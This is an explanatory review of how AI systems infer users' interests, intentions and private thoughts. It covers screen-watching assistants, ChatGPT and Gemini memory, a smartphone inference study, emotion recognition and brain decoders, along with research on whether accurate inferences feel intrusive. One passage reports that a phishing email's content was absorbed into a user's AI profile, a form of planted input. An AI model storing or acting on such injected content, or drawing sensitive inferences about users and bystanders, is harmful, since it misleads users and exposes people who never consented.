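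Some of the accurate statements were not very informative. One said that a participant knew investments can lose money, which is true of nearly everyone. Another participant recommended the system as a replacement for zodiac signs, which may imply that its statements were similarly vague. The screen test produced more specific statements, such as that one participant was unhappy with their job and that another might be stressed by unread emails. Both participants confirmed these descriptions of their mental states, which only they could check, but a test with five people can't show how often such guesses succeed.

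In the email test, participants flagged 7 of the 180 statements as violating their privacy preferences, and the audit had let those 7 through. One person flagged two and was surprised that the system had named friends. Another flagged three and described a statement based on a phishing email, whose content the system had mistaken for the participant's own interests. An outsider can therefore alter someone's user model just by sending them a message. It's unclear how much the audit contributed to the low number, because the researchers don't report how many harmless or sensitive observations it blocked.

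In the screen test, the audit allowed the system to store inferences on sensitive topics because the participant had viewed those topics and discussed them with other people. This is a mistake by the standards of contextual integrity, because the software is a different recipient from the people the participant talked to.

### Learning what a user intends by watching

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) builds on the general user model. Its assistant, Coco, watches the desktop with a model small enough to run on the user's machine. For every few seconds of activity, Coco writes a summary of what the user did, a guess at their immediate goal, a reason for helping or staying silent, and a yes-or-no decision on whether to help. The general user model periodically condenses these notes into lasting statements, so an intention that lasted a few seconds can contribute to a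 record of what someone is generally like.

Coco also learns from the user's reactions. It treats an accepted suggestion as evidence that it was right to offer help, and a dismissal as evidence that it was wrong. It also searches its notes for signs of trouble, such as the user repeating an operation or turning to an AI for help, to find times when it should have offered help but didn't. It then rewrites its own instructions. On one researcher's computer, it learned by the second day that a visible "TODO" often meant help was welcome. By the fifth day, it offered help only if the researcher was filling in the item, and stayed silent while the researcher read through the document. By the seventh, it had also learned that the researcher wanted help writing new text but preferred to insert verified content alone.

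Ten people used Coco for a week. The researchers scored it with a standard measure called F1:

> F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit was a suggestion the user approved of, a false alarm was one the user rejected, and a miss was a request for help when Coco had stayed silent. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515, or from roughly eight errors per hit to about two, so Coco got better at judging when help was welcome. The score doesn't measure how often Coco guessed the user's goal correctly, and a user who was stuck but never asked for help didn't count as a miss.

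Inferring the goal seems to help with the timing. In separate experiments with simulated users, Shao and colleagues had the model give its decision without first writing down the activity and the likely goal. The score fell in five of six comparisons.

Other assistants prepare for needs that haven't arisen yet. The agent in *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this between conversations. If a user schedules a project review, for example, the agent can predict that she will want a progress summary and draft one. Preparing ahead cut the number of turns per task by 14.8% in tests with simulated users. When a prediction isn't worth an interruption, the agent may store the prepared material in memory without telling the user, so its model of her can contain guesses about her future that she has never seen.

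### What ChatGPT and Gemini keep

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, the list depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, and tended to go out of date. Since April 2025, a background process OpenAI calls dreaming has also gone through users' past chats. The 2026 version keeps a summary of the user up to date. For instance, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

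Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports the results of OpenAI's own tests. Recall of facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and accuracy over longer periods rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. The tests measure how well ChatGPT uses the information it has about a user, so they don't show how often its inferences are true.

OpenAI's examples mix memory and inference. In one, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore for a user whose earlier chats showed that they like wildlife photography and quiet dinners. It plays down the city's food halls because the user dislikes "cramped solo seating". The user may have told ChatGPT this, or ChatGPT may have inferred it from complaints about other restaurants.

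ChatGPT's memory can draw on chats and, depending on the user's plan and region, on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read and correct the memory summary, but it may omit details, including any that OpenAI considers "unsuitable for the summary". A list of sources may appear below an answer, though it may not include everything that shaped the answer. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often without deleting the source. To remove a saved fact fully, a user has to delete the memory, the chat where it first came up, and any other copy in the summary, files or connected apps.

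*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* analysed 2,050 entries from ChatGPT's older saved memories, which users had requested from OpenAI and donated. The study recruited 80 people, nearly all in Europe and the United States, and 65 of them had entries. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request, much as in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. About 28% contained personal data as defined by the European Union's data protection law, and 7% contained specially protected kinds, mostly health data. OpenAI said in its documentation at the time that ChatGPT was trained not to store sensitive details unless the user asked. It now warns on its help page instead that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

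Of the entries, 52% recorded a mental state. Among these, 73% included a desire, 16% an intention and 14% an emotion. A language model also rated how well the user's history supported each entry. It classed 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as having weak support or none, so nearly a quarter went beyond what the person had said. For example, when someone asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". That is probably true, but the person could also have been asking for a friend's party.

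The real share of inferences may be higher, because the comparison treated earlier memories as part of the history, so one inference could count as support for the next. The paper's headline claim that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said has the same weakness. That claim is also based on the average share of a memory's words that appear anywhere in the history, and a false statement about someone can be made up entirely of words they have used.

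Google's equivalent is Personal Intelligence, which connects its Gemini chatbot to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search if the user switches this on. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that a person's emails and photos far exceed what the model can process at once, so Gemini searches them for relevant pieces when a request comes in. If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on her next trip, Gemini can look up her hotel booking, arrival time and past restaurant reservations. It may make some inferences only when it handles a request, so a page of stored memories wouldn't show them in advance.

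Google aims to keep Gemini from making assumptions about sensitive matters such as health unless the user asks. It trains its models on prompts, answers and the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that helped to produce those answers, but not directly on people's inboxes or photo libraries. Before training, it filters or obscures personal data in conversations, according to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. Even so, the training data can include a conclusion drawn from an email without including the email itself.

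Venkatachary openly acknowledges that Gemini makes errors but doesn't say how often. Gemini might conclude from a ticket receipt that a user loves heavy metal when the tickets were a present for his brother. It might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner who has left, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user said he doesn't usually eat steak.

### What a phone reveals to an app

Advertisers and app developers can also build user models, often from data that people have already agreed to share. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) made an app called Priva-See to find out what such companies could infer. They recruited 465 adults in the United States, who gave the app access to their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos, and on iPhones also to their reminders. Facebook's and Instagram's apps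 can collect the first four types of data.

To find photos that were likely to be revealing, the app prioritised screenshots, favourites, and folders with names like "private" or "secret". It also assumed that the most common location in the photos was the person's home and looked for pictures taken far from there. Two open Llama models then drafted inferences from each type of data, and a further step selected the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. This took less than three minutes on average.

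| Type of inference | Share | Example of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 24.7% | The phone's coordinates, converted to an address |
| Financial status | 17.4% | A calendar entry about applying for nutrition benefits |
| Relationships | 11.3% | A contact with "Tinder" as the organisation |
| Medical conditions | 8.5% | A rheumatoid centre among the contacts |
| Religion | 4.5% | A term common in the Mormon church among the contacts |
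| Mental health | 2.6% | A calendar entry reading "Happy 2 Months on Concerta", an ADHD medicine |
| Politics | 2.4% | The neighbourhood's voting history |

Employment, interests, demographics and education each made up 8% to 10% of the inferences, and some inferences belonged to more than one type. Nearly all of these are attributes, but some of the clearest inferences about intentions were in the reproductive health category (0.3%), which typically concerned plans to have or avoid a pregnancy.

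Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. They tended to be more comfortable with the accurate ones. Radway and colleagues cite an earlier test in which large data brokers were 24.4% accurate on age and gender. The comparison favors Priva-See, which could choose its five most promising guesses about each person, while the earlier test fixed the attributes in advance. Many of Priva-See's inferences also began with "You or someone close to you", which makes a statement about an illness much easier to get right.

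Radway and colleagues sorted the errors into three groups:

- Accurate-adjacent inferences were close to the truth but had the wrong time (18.7% of the errors) or the wrong person (11.9%). The app told one participant that they had a connection to a horse, after misidentifying a daughter in a photo.
- Incorrect assumptions applied a general pattern to someone it didn't fit. Wrong guesses about income were the most common error of all (33.3%), often because the participant lived in a wealthy area.
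- Incorrect inferences came from faulty facts or faulty reasoning, such as a wrong address or a misread acronym.

The income errors may be less common in other groups. About 29% of participants earned under $25,000 a year, compared with 8% of the population by the researchers' figures, so income guesses based on neighbourhood were more likely to be too high. An advertiser might also not mind an error that is close to the truth, such as mistaking the parent of a child who rides for the rider, since the parent may buy the riding boots.

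Radway and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what a large company could do. They used general-purpose open models without training them for advertising, and ran them on eight graphics processors with a limit of three minutes per person. The app saw only ten photos and no location history. A company such as Meta has tens of thousands of processors and can analyse new data continuously. The lower-bound claim is convincing for how much a company could infer, but less so for the 48.8% figure, because a company that drew hundreds of inferences about each person, not just the five best, could learn far more while being wrong more often.

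### Inferences about other people

About 70% of Priva-See's inferences concerned the participant, 24% "the user or someone close to them", 10% a family member or relationship, 2% a child and 1% somebody else. These groups overlap, so between 30% and 37% of the inferences were, or may have been, about someone who had never installed the app. One participant's calendar contained a name and the word "Ultrasound", from which Priva-See inferred that a sister-in-law was pregnant. Oncology appointments in another calendar revealed a relative's cancer, and a children's genetics clinic in a contact list pointed to a child with a genetic condition.

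The general user model raises the same problem. One of Gumbo's most successful suggestions was a plan for moving house. It drew on a participant's conversation with a roommate, half of which wasn't in English, and on their shared budget. The participant had agreed to the study, but the roommate's messages were also on the screen.

In contextual integrity terms, the sender and the subject are different people here, and only the sender gives permission. One tap on "Allow" could give Priva-See the details of up to 5,000 contacts. Even a mistake about the user can expose someone else, as when a participant replied that her husband was the one with the moderately high income. A user who notices an error can try to correct it, but the sister-in-law probably doesn't know that the inference exists.

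## How emotions and thoughts are read from the body and brain

The phone and desktop studies relied on what people had typed, viewed or stored. AI systems can also draw inferences from the body, using equipment that ranges from a laptop camera to electrodes in the brain.

| Signal | Equipment | What the equipment measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face, voice and gaze | Camera, microphone or eye tracker | Muscle movements, sound, where the eyes point |
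| Brain activity from outside the skull | Electrodes on the scalp (EEG), a magnetic helmet (MEG) or a hospital scanner (fMRI) | Weak electrical or magnetic fields, or changes in blood oxygen |
| Brain activity from inside the skull | Electrodes that surgeons implant | The firing of nerve cells near each electrode |

Software has to infer feelings and thoughts from what these devices measure, and the evidence for these inferences is much stronger in some cases than in others. Some laws now treat neural data, including brain recordings, as a separate category of data.

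### Faces, voices and eyes

Emotion recognition software usually starts by measuring an expression. For a face, it locates points such as the corners of the mouth and works out which muscles have moved. For a voice, it measures pitch, loudness and speed. A classifier trained on labelled examples then converts the measurements into a word such as "angry". Newer systems often skip the measuring and learn directly from raw video or sound.

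The labels come either from actors who posed the emotion or from observers who named the emotion they saw. Accuracy on these examples, like GPT-4's score on the Reddit profiles, measures agreement with the labels, which may not match what the person felt. Posed expressions are also clearer than most real ones, so a high score in the laboratory is weak evidence that a system will be accurate on a dim video call.

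Many psychologists object that facial expressions are weak evidence of feelings. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research in 2019 and concluded that people often feel an emotion without making the expected expression, and often make that expression for other reasons. People scowl when they are angry, but also when they are concentrating or have the sun in their eyes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an office worker is angry 5% of the time and scowls during 30% of her angry moments and 10% of the others. She is three times as likely to scowl when angry, but because she is rarely angry, Bayes' rule gives only a 14% probability that she is angry when she scowls. Software that labeled every scowl as anger would be wrong about roughly six out of seven of her scowls, even if it detected scowls perfectly.

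The objection is weaker when the face is one cue among several. If the same worker has just typed a furious reply and deleted it, and she is ten times as likely to do this when angry as when not, the probability that she is angry rises to 61%. An assistant that monitors her screen could have both cues. The case against reading emotions from faces alone seems strong, but it doesn't show that a system with access to someone's messages, voice and calendar would do as badly. The European Union has restricted emotion recognition at work and in schools, where people can't easily refuse to be filmed.

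Gaze data is similarly ambiguous. An eye tracker can show that a shopper keeps looking at a price, but not whether she is tempted or appalled by it.

### How a brain decoder learns

Researchers train a brain decoder on examples for which they already know the answer. A person watches pictures or listens to stories while a machine records their brain. An AI model converts each picture or sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that items with similar content get similar lists. The decoder then learns to predict the embedding from the brain activity. One simple way to do this is ridge regression:

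> choose W to minimise Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − W xᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here xᵢ is the brain activity recorded during item i, sᵢ is that item's embedding, and W is the table of weights the decoder learns. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a decoder with thousands of measurements and few examples would fit the noise. The weights are learned from one person's brain activity, so a decoder trained on one volunteer usually works badly on another.

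Once trained, the decoder predicts an embedding from a new recording, and a second model looks for words or a picture to match it. The neuroscientist Tomoyasu Horikawa built such a system in 2025, training it on brain scans of six people and the captions of more than 2,000 videos. His text generator searches for the sentence closest to the predicted embedding, according to Scientific American.

An earlier decoder, from 2023, worked in the opposite direction. It proposed many word sequences, predicted the brain activity each would cause, and compared the predictions with the actual scan, as Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* explains. In terms of probability, such a decoder looks for the words with the highest value of

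> P(words) × P(recorded brain activity | words)

Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and their colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin trained a separate decoder for each of three people, who each spent about 16 hours in an fMRI scanner listening to stories. The decoder uses a language model to estimate how likely a sequence of words is in ordinary English, and brain recordings to estimate how well that sequence fits the person's brain activity. It often recovered the gist of a new story but seldom the exact words. It also needed the person's cooperation, because decoders trained on other people did poorly and participants could defeat their own by silently doing something else, such as naming animals.

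The formula also shows that when the brain signal is weak, the decoder's output depends mostly on the language model and may be a fluent sentence that the person never had in mind. Good studies therefore also test the decoder on the wrong recording. If the output is just as good, it came from the language model.

### Pictures from a scanner

Identifying the picture a person has seen from their brain scans once required a great deal of scanning. *MindEye2* (2024) tested a system on four people, using their scans to pick the picture they had seen from a set of candidates. With 40 hours of training data from each person, the system chose correctly at least 96% of the time. With one hour, its accuracy ranged from 38% to 78%, depending on the person. The system can train on less data from a new person because it first learns from other people's scans and then adjusts to that person's.

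In *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI*, Iyer, Tu and colleagues (2026) adapted MindEye2 to produce results while the person was still in the scanner. They pretrained it on data from seven people, then used about an hour of scans from one new participant, who was an author of the paper. They used a 3-tesla scanner, a type found in tens of thousands of hospitals and universities. Earlier work mostly relied on rarer, stronger machines. The system had to pick the right picture out of 50, so guessing would succeed 2% of the time.

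| Time until the result | Correct picture chosen |
| --- | --- |
| 14.5 seconds | 36% |
| 36 seconds | 58% |
| 2.7 minutes | 66% |
| About a day | 76% |

Some of the delay is biological, since the blood-oxygen signal that fMRI measures typically peaks four to six seconds after a picture appears. Waiting longer also lets the software separate one picture's signal from the next.

The same system also generated images, which is harder than choosing from a list. Iyer and colleagues tested whether each image resembled the true picture more than a wrong one. The fastest version passed 63% of the time on a measure that compares the pictures' general content, where chance would give 50%. An image generator will draw a sharp, convincing lighthouse even if the brain signal didn't clearly indicate one, so how convincing a reconstruction looks is a poor guide to its accuracy.

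Brain-IT, a newer model that drew attention in autumn 2026, is highly accurate even with little data, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Учёные улучшили реконструкцию увиденных человеком изображений по активности мозга*, a Russian news report. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) tries to reconstruct what someone sees without any training on that person. The need for hours of personal training data was once a strong protection against this kind of decoding, but that protection is disappearing. Decoding still requires the person to lie motionless in a scanner. Iyer and colleagues' participant also kept his eyes on a red dot and pressed a button for each picture.

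Diemer (2026) reports in *«Sehr beeindruckend»: KI rekonstruiert Bilder direkt aus dem Gehirn* that developers hope eventually to make dreams visible. Nobody could fully check a reconstructed dream, because there is no known picture to compare it with, and the main evidence would be the dreamer's memory.

### Words from outside the skull

Researchers score decoded text by its error rate:

> word error rate = (words replaced + words missing + words added) / words in the true sentence

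If someone means "I need my glasses" and the decoder produces "I need good glasses", the word error rate is 25%, because one of the four words is wrong. The character error rate applies the same calculation to letters.

The best-known system that works without surgery is Meta's Brain2Qwerty. In *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 35 healthy volunteers as they typed sentences they had just memorised. With a helmet that measures the brain's magnetic fields, the average character error rate was 29%, ranging from 18% for the best participant to 47% for the worst. With scalp electrodes, the average was 65%.

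The volunteers were skilled touch typists, and the software analysed half a second of brain activity for every keystroke, starting 200 milliseconds before the key went down. A language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia then corrected the output towards plausible Spanish (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*). Much of the signal probably came from commands to the fingers, so describing the result as turning thoughts into text would overstate it. An observer could have got the same text from the keyboard without errors.

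Inner speech, the silent voice many people use to talk to themselves, is much harder to detect through the scalp. *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (Suva, Sajin and colleagues, 2026) tested one decoder on three public datasets, with 10, 4 and 3 participants. When a person silently said one of four commands, the decoder identified it 39.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With eight possible words, it was right 20.6% of the time on one dataset and 25.5% on another, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

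They then tried ten decoders, including a large pretrained one, and all reached about the same accuracy. This suggests that better AI alone won't solve the problem, because the recordings are too noisy or too few. Some earlier papers report accuracies above 80% or even 95% on similar tasks, but Suva and colleagues attribute several of these results to errors such as letting information from the test recordings leak into training.

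More data might make decoding more accurate. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Jain (2026) recorded one person's EEG for about 49 hours while some 240,000 words flashed up on a screen. The decoder ranked the right word among its top ten guesses more often than chance. Its performance rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the data brought roughly the same gain, and it showed no sign of levelling off. Collecting enough data for large gains would be hard for a laboratory, but less so for a company whose customers wear its headset every day.

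Jain wanted to study spontaneous inner speech but used reading as a substitute. Nobody can record inner speech with a reliable transcript, because the only person who could write the transcript would have to interrupt the thought to do so. The same difficulty makes a chatbot's guesses about mood hard to check, and a better sensor doesn't remove it.

AIR-O, a system from the start-up Alljoined, uses scalp recordings to draw the object a person is paying attention to, even when several are in view. Adapting it to a new user now takes 15 minutes of recording, down from about 20 hours, according to company figures reported by Antipov (2026) in *Больше негде спрятаться*. The company used fairly cheap equipment to record 20 volunteers' responses to pictures, more than 1.6 million in total. It has demonstrated the system briefly but hasn't published detailed accuracy results, so the shorter set-up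 time is more credible than the quality of the drawings.

### Inner speech from implants

Electrodes inside the brain avoid the blurring caused by the skull. People with paralysis already use them to communicate by trying to speak, even if they make no intelligible sound. *MAS-BIT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a word error rate of 3.6% on a standard test of decoding attempted speech.

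These implants can detect some words that a person only imagines saying. In 2023, there was still reason to think they would leave private thoughts alone. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* argued that imagined speech probably bypasses most of the areas that control the mouth and tongue, where many of the electrodes go. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* with four people who had severe speech loss from a stroke or from ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Inner speech produced much the same pattern in these areas as attempted speech, only weaker. From one woman's recordings, a simple classifier could tell which of seven words she was imagining 73% of the time, compared with 14% by chance.

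Three of the four participants then imagined whole sentences, which the system decoded in real time. It was trained on up to an hour of each person's inner speech, plus older recordings of their attempted speech. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates between 26% and 54%. All three preferred inner speech to attempted speech because it took less effort.

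The participants in these tests cooperated by imagining the sentences that the researchers showed them. Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. One participant had to remember a sequence of three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. The activity in her speech area revealed the arrows, probably because she was repeating "up, right, up" to herself. The signal disappeared when she instead copied a line drawing, which requires the same hand movements but no words. While two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the numbers that the decoder produced tended to rise.

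So decoding doesn't strictly require cooperation, at least from someone who already has an implant and a trained decoder, but only a narrow range of thoughts can be decoded without it. For example, when Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about a favourite film quote, the decoder produced more words than when participants were told to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. The team chose not to publish it, partly out of concern for the participants' mental privacy.

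ZME Science's *brain implant translates silent inner speech into words* quotes the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, who called the recordings of spontaneous thinking "mostly garbage" because much thought isn't verbal. The New York Times (2025) reported that some researchers consider language essential to thought, while others cite evidence that much thinking doesn't use it. If Fedorenko is right, even a perfect decoder of inner speech would miss most of what goes on in someone's mind. But it would still expose the thoughts people do put into words, such as phone numbers, passwords and what they would like to say to their boss.

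Later work has mostly made inner-speech decoders easier to build. In *Decoding Inner Speech with an End-to-End Brain-to-Text Neural Interface*, Zhang, He and colleagues pretrained part of a decoder on recordings from several tasks and species, and what it learned carried over to both attempted and imagined speech. In *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, Myle reports that Elon Musk's implant company turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words in the voice he had before his illness. The peer-reviewed results have not yet been published.

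In December 2026, RuxyTrace reported that it had connected the public recordings from the 2025 study to Qwen2.5-7B, a small, freely available language model from Alibaba. Antipov (2026), in *Ваши мысли больше не только ваши*, describes how a small added network converted readings from 128 electrodes into numbers and inserted them partway through Qwen's layers, without retraining Qwen. Of 100 imagined sentences, the system reproduced 21 exactly and was off by one word in another 23. When the researchers substituted recordings of other sentences, it reproduced none exactly, so the exact matches depended on the recordings and not on the language model alone.

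About half the words were correct overall, worse than the 2025 system's result with the same small vocabulary. The more important change is that more people can do this, because RuxyTrace needed neither a patient nor a laboratory of its own. It did need about 1,000 recordings from the person concerned, who had deliberately imagined sentences built from 50 known words.

### The imagined password

An implant that decodes inner speech could say aloud something its user meant to keep private. Kunz and colleagues tested a safeguard that blocks output until the user imagines a password. They chose "chitty chitty bang bang" because it sounds distinctive and rarely comes up in ordinary thought.

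One participant imagined 40 sentences twice, once with the password in front and once without. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%), producing output after the password and none without it. The result comes from a single day of testing with one person, who was told when to think of the password.

RuxyTrace's version was less convenient. It blocked all 33 recordings it should have, but accepted the correct password only 35 times out of 47. For privacy, rejecting a correct password is a better mistake than letting through a recording that should be blocked, though a user who has to repeat the phrase one time in four may be tempted to turn the safeguard off. The 33 successes also can't rule out occasional leaks, because even with a true leak rate of 9%, a run of 33 without a leak would happen about one time in 20.

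The password controls only the system's output. To recognise the phrase, the decoder has to process the user's inner speech all the time, and the software holds back the words until the phrase appears. This protects the user from accidentally saying something in front of a visitor, but it would not protect her from anyone who controlled the decoder and kept the withheld words.

Kunz and colleagues also tried a method that stops the words from being decoded at all, for implants that rely on attempted speech. Trying to speak shifts the average brain activity in a consistent direction, which they call the motor-intent dimension:

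> v = (c_attempted − c_inner) / ‖c_attempted − c_inner‖

Here c_attempted and c_inner are the average activity when a person tries to say a set of words and when they only imagine saying them. Because the two differ, a decoder can learn to treat inner speech as silence. The researchers trained one on both kinds of speech, labelling every imagined sentence as silence. In tests on stored recordings, it ignored inner speech almost entirely and decoded attempted speech as well as before. However, its users would have to keep trying to speak, a tiring effort that inner-speech decoding was meant to spare them.

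## When people find an accurate inference intrusive

A user may find it intrusive when her implant correctly decodes a thought she meant to keep to herself, whereas wrongly decoded words are a nuisance. Cases like this suggest that people object to accuracy itself. If they do, people will like a system less each time its guesses improve, and developers can do little about that except make their systems less accurate.

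Testing the claim requires stating it more precisely. Suppose a chatbot guesses that Alice, who wanted help with a sick-leave email, has a chronic illness. If she objects to accuracy itself, she should mind the guess more when it is right than when it is wrong, with the topic, wording and all else unchanged. But she might mind any guess about her health, right or wrong, or mind this one only because she didn't expect a writing aid to make it. Most research on the question measures eeriness, creepiness or discomfort, which are similar to, but not the same as, judging that something crosses a boundary.

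### Robots that read minds

Kang and Sundar (2020), in *Social robots with a theory of mind (ToM)*, had people read about a robot called Pepper and an earlier user who had made a sarcastic remark. In one version Pepper recognised the sarcasm, in another it misread the remark, and in a third it made a neutral comment. Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022), in *Mind-Reading Machines*, cite the experiment as showing that people rate a robot worse for understanding sarcasm than for missing it. In their own summary, Kang and Sundar report the narrower finding that men reacted more negatively than women to the Pepper that understood, and expected to enjoy its company less.

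Sarcasm is also an odd test of privacy, because sarcastic people usually want others to notice. Kang and Sundar mainly asked whether such a robot threatens people's sense that humans are unique. Describing Pepper as a member of their own group made participants feel closer to it but increased that threat. Someone can dislike a robot for being too human without feeling that it has learned anything private.

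Grundke and colleagues ran two experiments, with 335 and 536 people in the United States, and registered their predictions in advance. Participants read about a fictional robot called Ellix, which has more than 100 sensors that observe a person's irises, voice, posture and small head movements. One group read that Ellix could detect what people think, for example what they want to do and whether they know the answer to a question. Another group read that it could detect what people feel, for example whether answering a question makes them anxious. In the first experiment, a third group read about a robot that had the same sensors but served only as an everyday tool. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, and the researchers combined these ratings into an eeriness score.

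| What Ellix could do | Mean eeriness, first experiment | Mean eeriness, second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect thoughts | 4.01 | 4.08 |
| Detect emotions | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Serve as a tool | 3.50 | (not tested) |

Readers of the thought-detecting text were more unsettled than readers of the emotion-detecting text by 0.35 standard deviations (Cohen's d) in the first experiment and 0.37 in the second. These are fairly small effects. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random reader of the thought-detecting text would be more unsettled than a random reader of the emotion-detecting text about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Only the first experiment measured people's general opinion of the robot, which did not differ reliably between the two texts.

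Grundke and colleagues think the gap exists because people are used to others noticing their emotions and have learned to control what they show, but have had no such practice with their thoughts. They also expected the gap to be wider among people who score low on honesty and humility, whose plans may differ more from what they let others see. They found no sign of this, which is some evidence against the idea that only people with something to hide would mind.

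These experiments are relevant to inferences about intentions because the thought-detecting Ellix could detect many of them. The texts varied what Ellix detected, not how often it was right, so the experiments don't show that people object to accuracy. The everyday tool scored about as high as the emotion detector, so much of the unease may come from the idea of a machine with 100 sensors watching one's eyes, whatever it detects.

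### Accurate advertising profiles

The best evidence that accuracy disturbs people comes from *What Does It Mean to Be Creepy?* (Reitinger, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a study of people's real browsing. The researchers built a browser extension that shows users what advertising trackers could learn about them, and 200 people in the United States used one of three versions for a week. Seventy-three of them had the fullest version, which included ten displays designed to be provocative. One estimated the user's bedtime from late-night browsing, and another listed interests that might be sensitive, such as reproductive health. Participants rated how creepy each display was, and how accurately it reflected both their browsing and them as a person.

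In Reitinger and colleagues' study, people who thought a display reflected them accurately tended to find it creepier, but only for five of the 18 displays across the three versions. The correlations for those five ranged from 0.31 to 0.57, where 1 would mean that the two ratings always rose together and 0 that they were unrelated. The strongest was for a summary of the advertisements the person had seen. There was no reliable correlation for the other 13 displays, although the paper lists among its main findings that people found accurate displays creepier than inaccurate ones.

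Sixty-one percent of participants agreed that accuracy was related to creepiness. Someone who finds errors creepy could also have agreed, because the question was only whether the two were related.

The researchers then used one statistical model of all the ratings to estimate how each opinion about a display changes the odds of a higher creepiness rating when the other opinions stay the same.

| Participant's opinion of the display | Odds ratio |
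| --- | --- |
| It would be creepy for data brokers to sell this | 9.0 |
| It increases my concern about privacy | 5.4 |
| It makes me want to protect my privacy | 3.1 |
| It accurately reflects my browsing | 1.0 |
| It accurately reflects me | 0.8 |

An odds ratio of 0.8 means that people who thought a display reflected them accurately had about 20% lower odds of giving it a higher creepiness rating. Reitinger and colleagues discuss this result under a heading that says accuracy somewhat increases creepiness, but a ratio below 1 indicates a decrease. The effect is small and could be close to zero, since plausible values for the ratio range from 0.6 to 1.0.

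The correlations and the model can both be right. An accurate display may make people worry about their privacy, and that worry may make the display seem creepy. The model compares people who are equally worried, so it excludes this indirect effect. The remaining effect is closer to that of accuracy itself, and it doesn't increase creepiness. This comparison can introduce its own distortions, so the model's 0.8 is weak evidence that accuracy reassures anyone. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy itself disturbs people.

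Opinions also varied widely. In the fullest version, 85% of people found at least one display creepy, but no single display seemed creepy to more than 66% of those who saw it. People with later estimated bedtimes did not find the bedtime display any creepier than others did. While 57% of participants found Google's guesses about a person's age, income and similar attributes creepy, 82% thought it would be creepy for a data broker to sell them. One participant said the very attempt to collect data "doesn't have to be accurate to be creepy".

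Reitinger and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier studies of advertising profiles found the opposite of their main result. In one, people who looked at Twitter's inferences about them were more comfortable with the accurate ones, thought them fairer and wanted to see more of them. Reitinger and colleagues suggest that their results differed because their study used current browsing, and people may judge an old profile less reliably because their interests have changed.

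### Reactions to inferences from people's own phones

Priva-See's 465 participants also rated how comfortable they were with each inference the app drew from the data on their phones. They were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Radway and colleagues had thought that people might find the accurate ones creepy and the mistakes a relief.

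The overall relationship between accuracy and comfort was weak. Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two sets of ratings agree in order, was 0.263. Squaring it gives about 0.07, so accuracy accounts for only about 7% of the variation in comfort rankings.

The positive correlation may also partly reflect how people answer questions. Each person rated both accuracy and comfort, one right after the other. Someone who dislikes being told she has money problems may be inclined to rate the statement inaccurate, which would make accurate inferences look more comfortable than they are. This could explain some of the gap between 66% and 27%, but seems unlikely to explain all of a gap that wide.

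When people were uncomfortable with an accurate inference, 65.3% of their explanations mentioned that the information was sensitive or private, and only 15.5% mentioned accuracy. One person objected to an inference about a connection to addiction recovery because it might reveal who in their life was in recovery. Another, whose job involved confidential clients, called the app's use of personal and work information "very invasive and upsetting". When people were comfortable with an accurate inference, they often explained that it wasn't sensitive (40.7%). Some added that it was obvious, that it was true of many people, or that anyone could find it on LinkedIn.

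Wrong inferences could still be harmful. Some people worried about what might follow from one, including a person who described themselves as "so broke" and didn't want the tax authorities or a burglar to think otherwise. Others enjoyed the same kind of mistake, including a person whose income the app had overestimated, who said they would like to have a high income and have people think so. Whether an error is flattering clearly affects how people react to it, and a study can't show this if it treats all errors alike.

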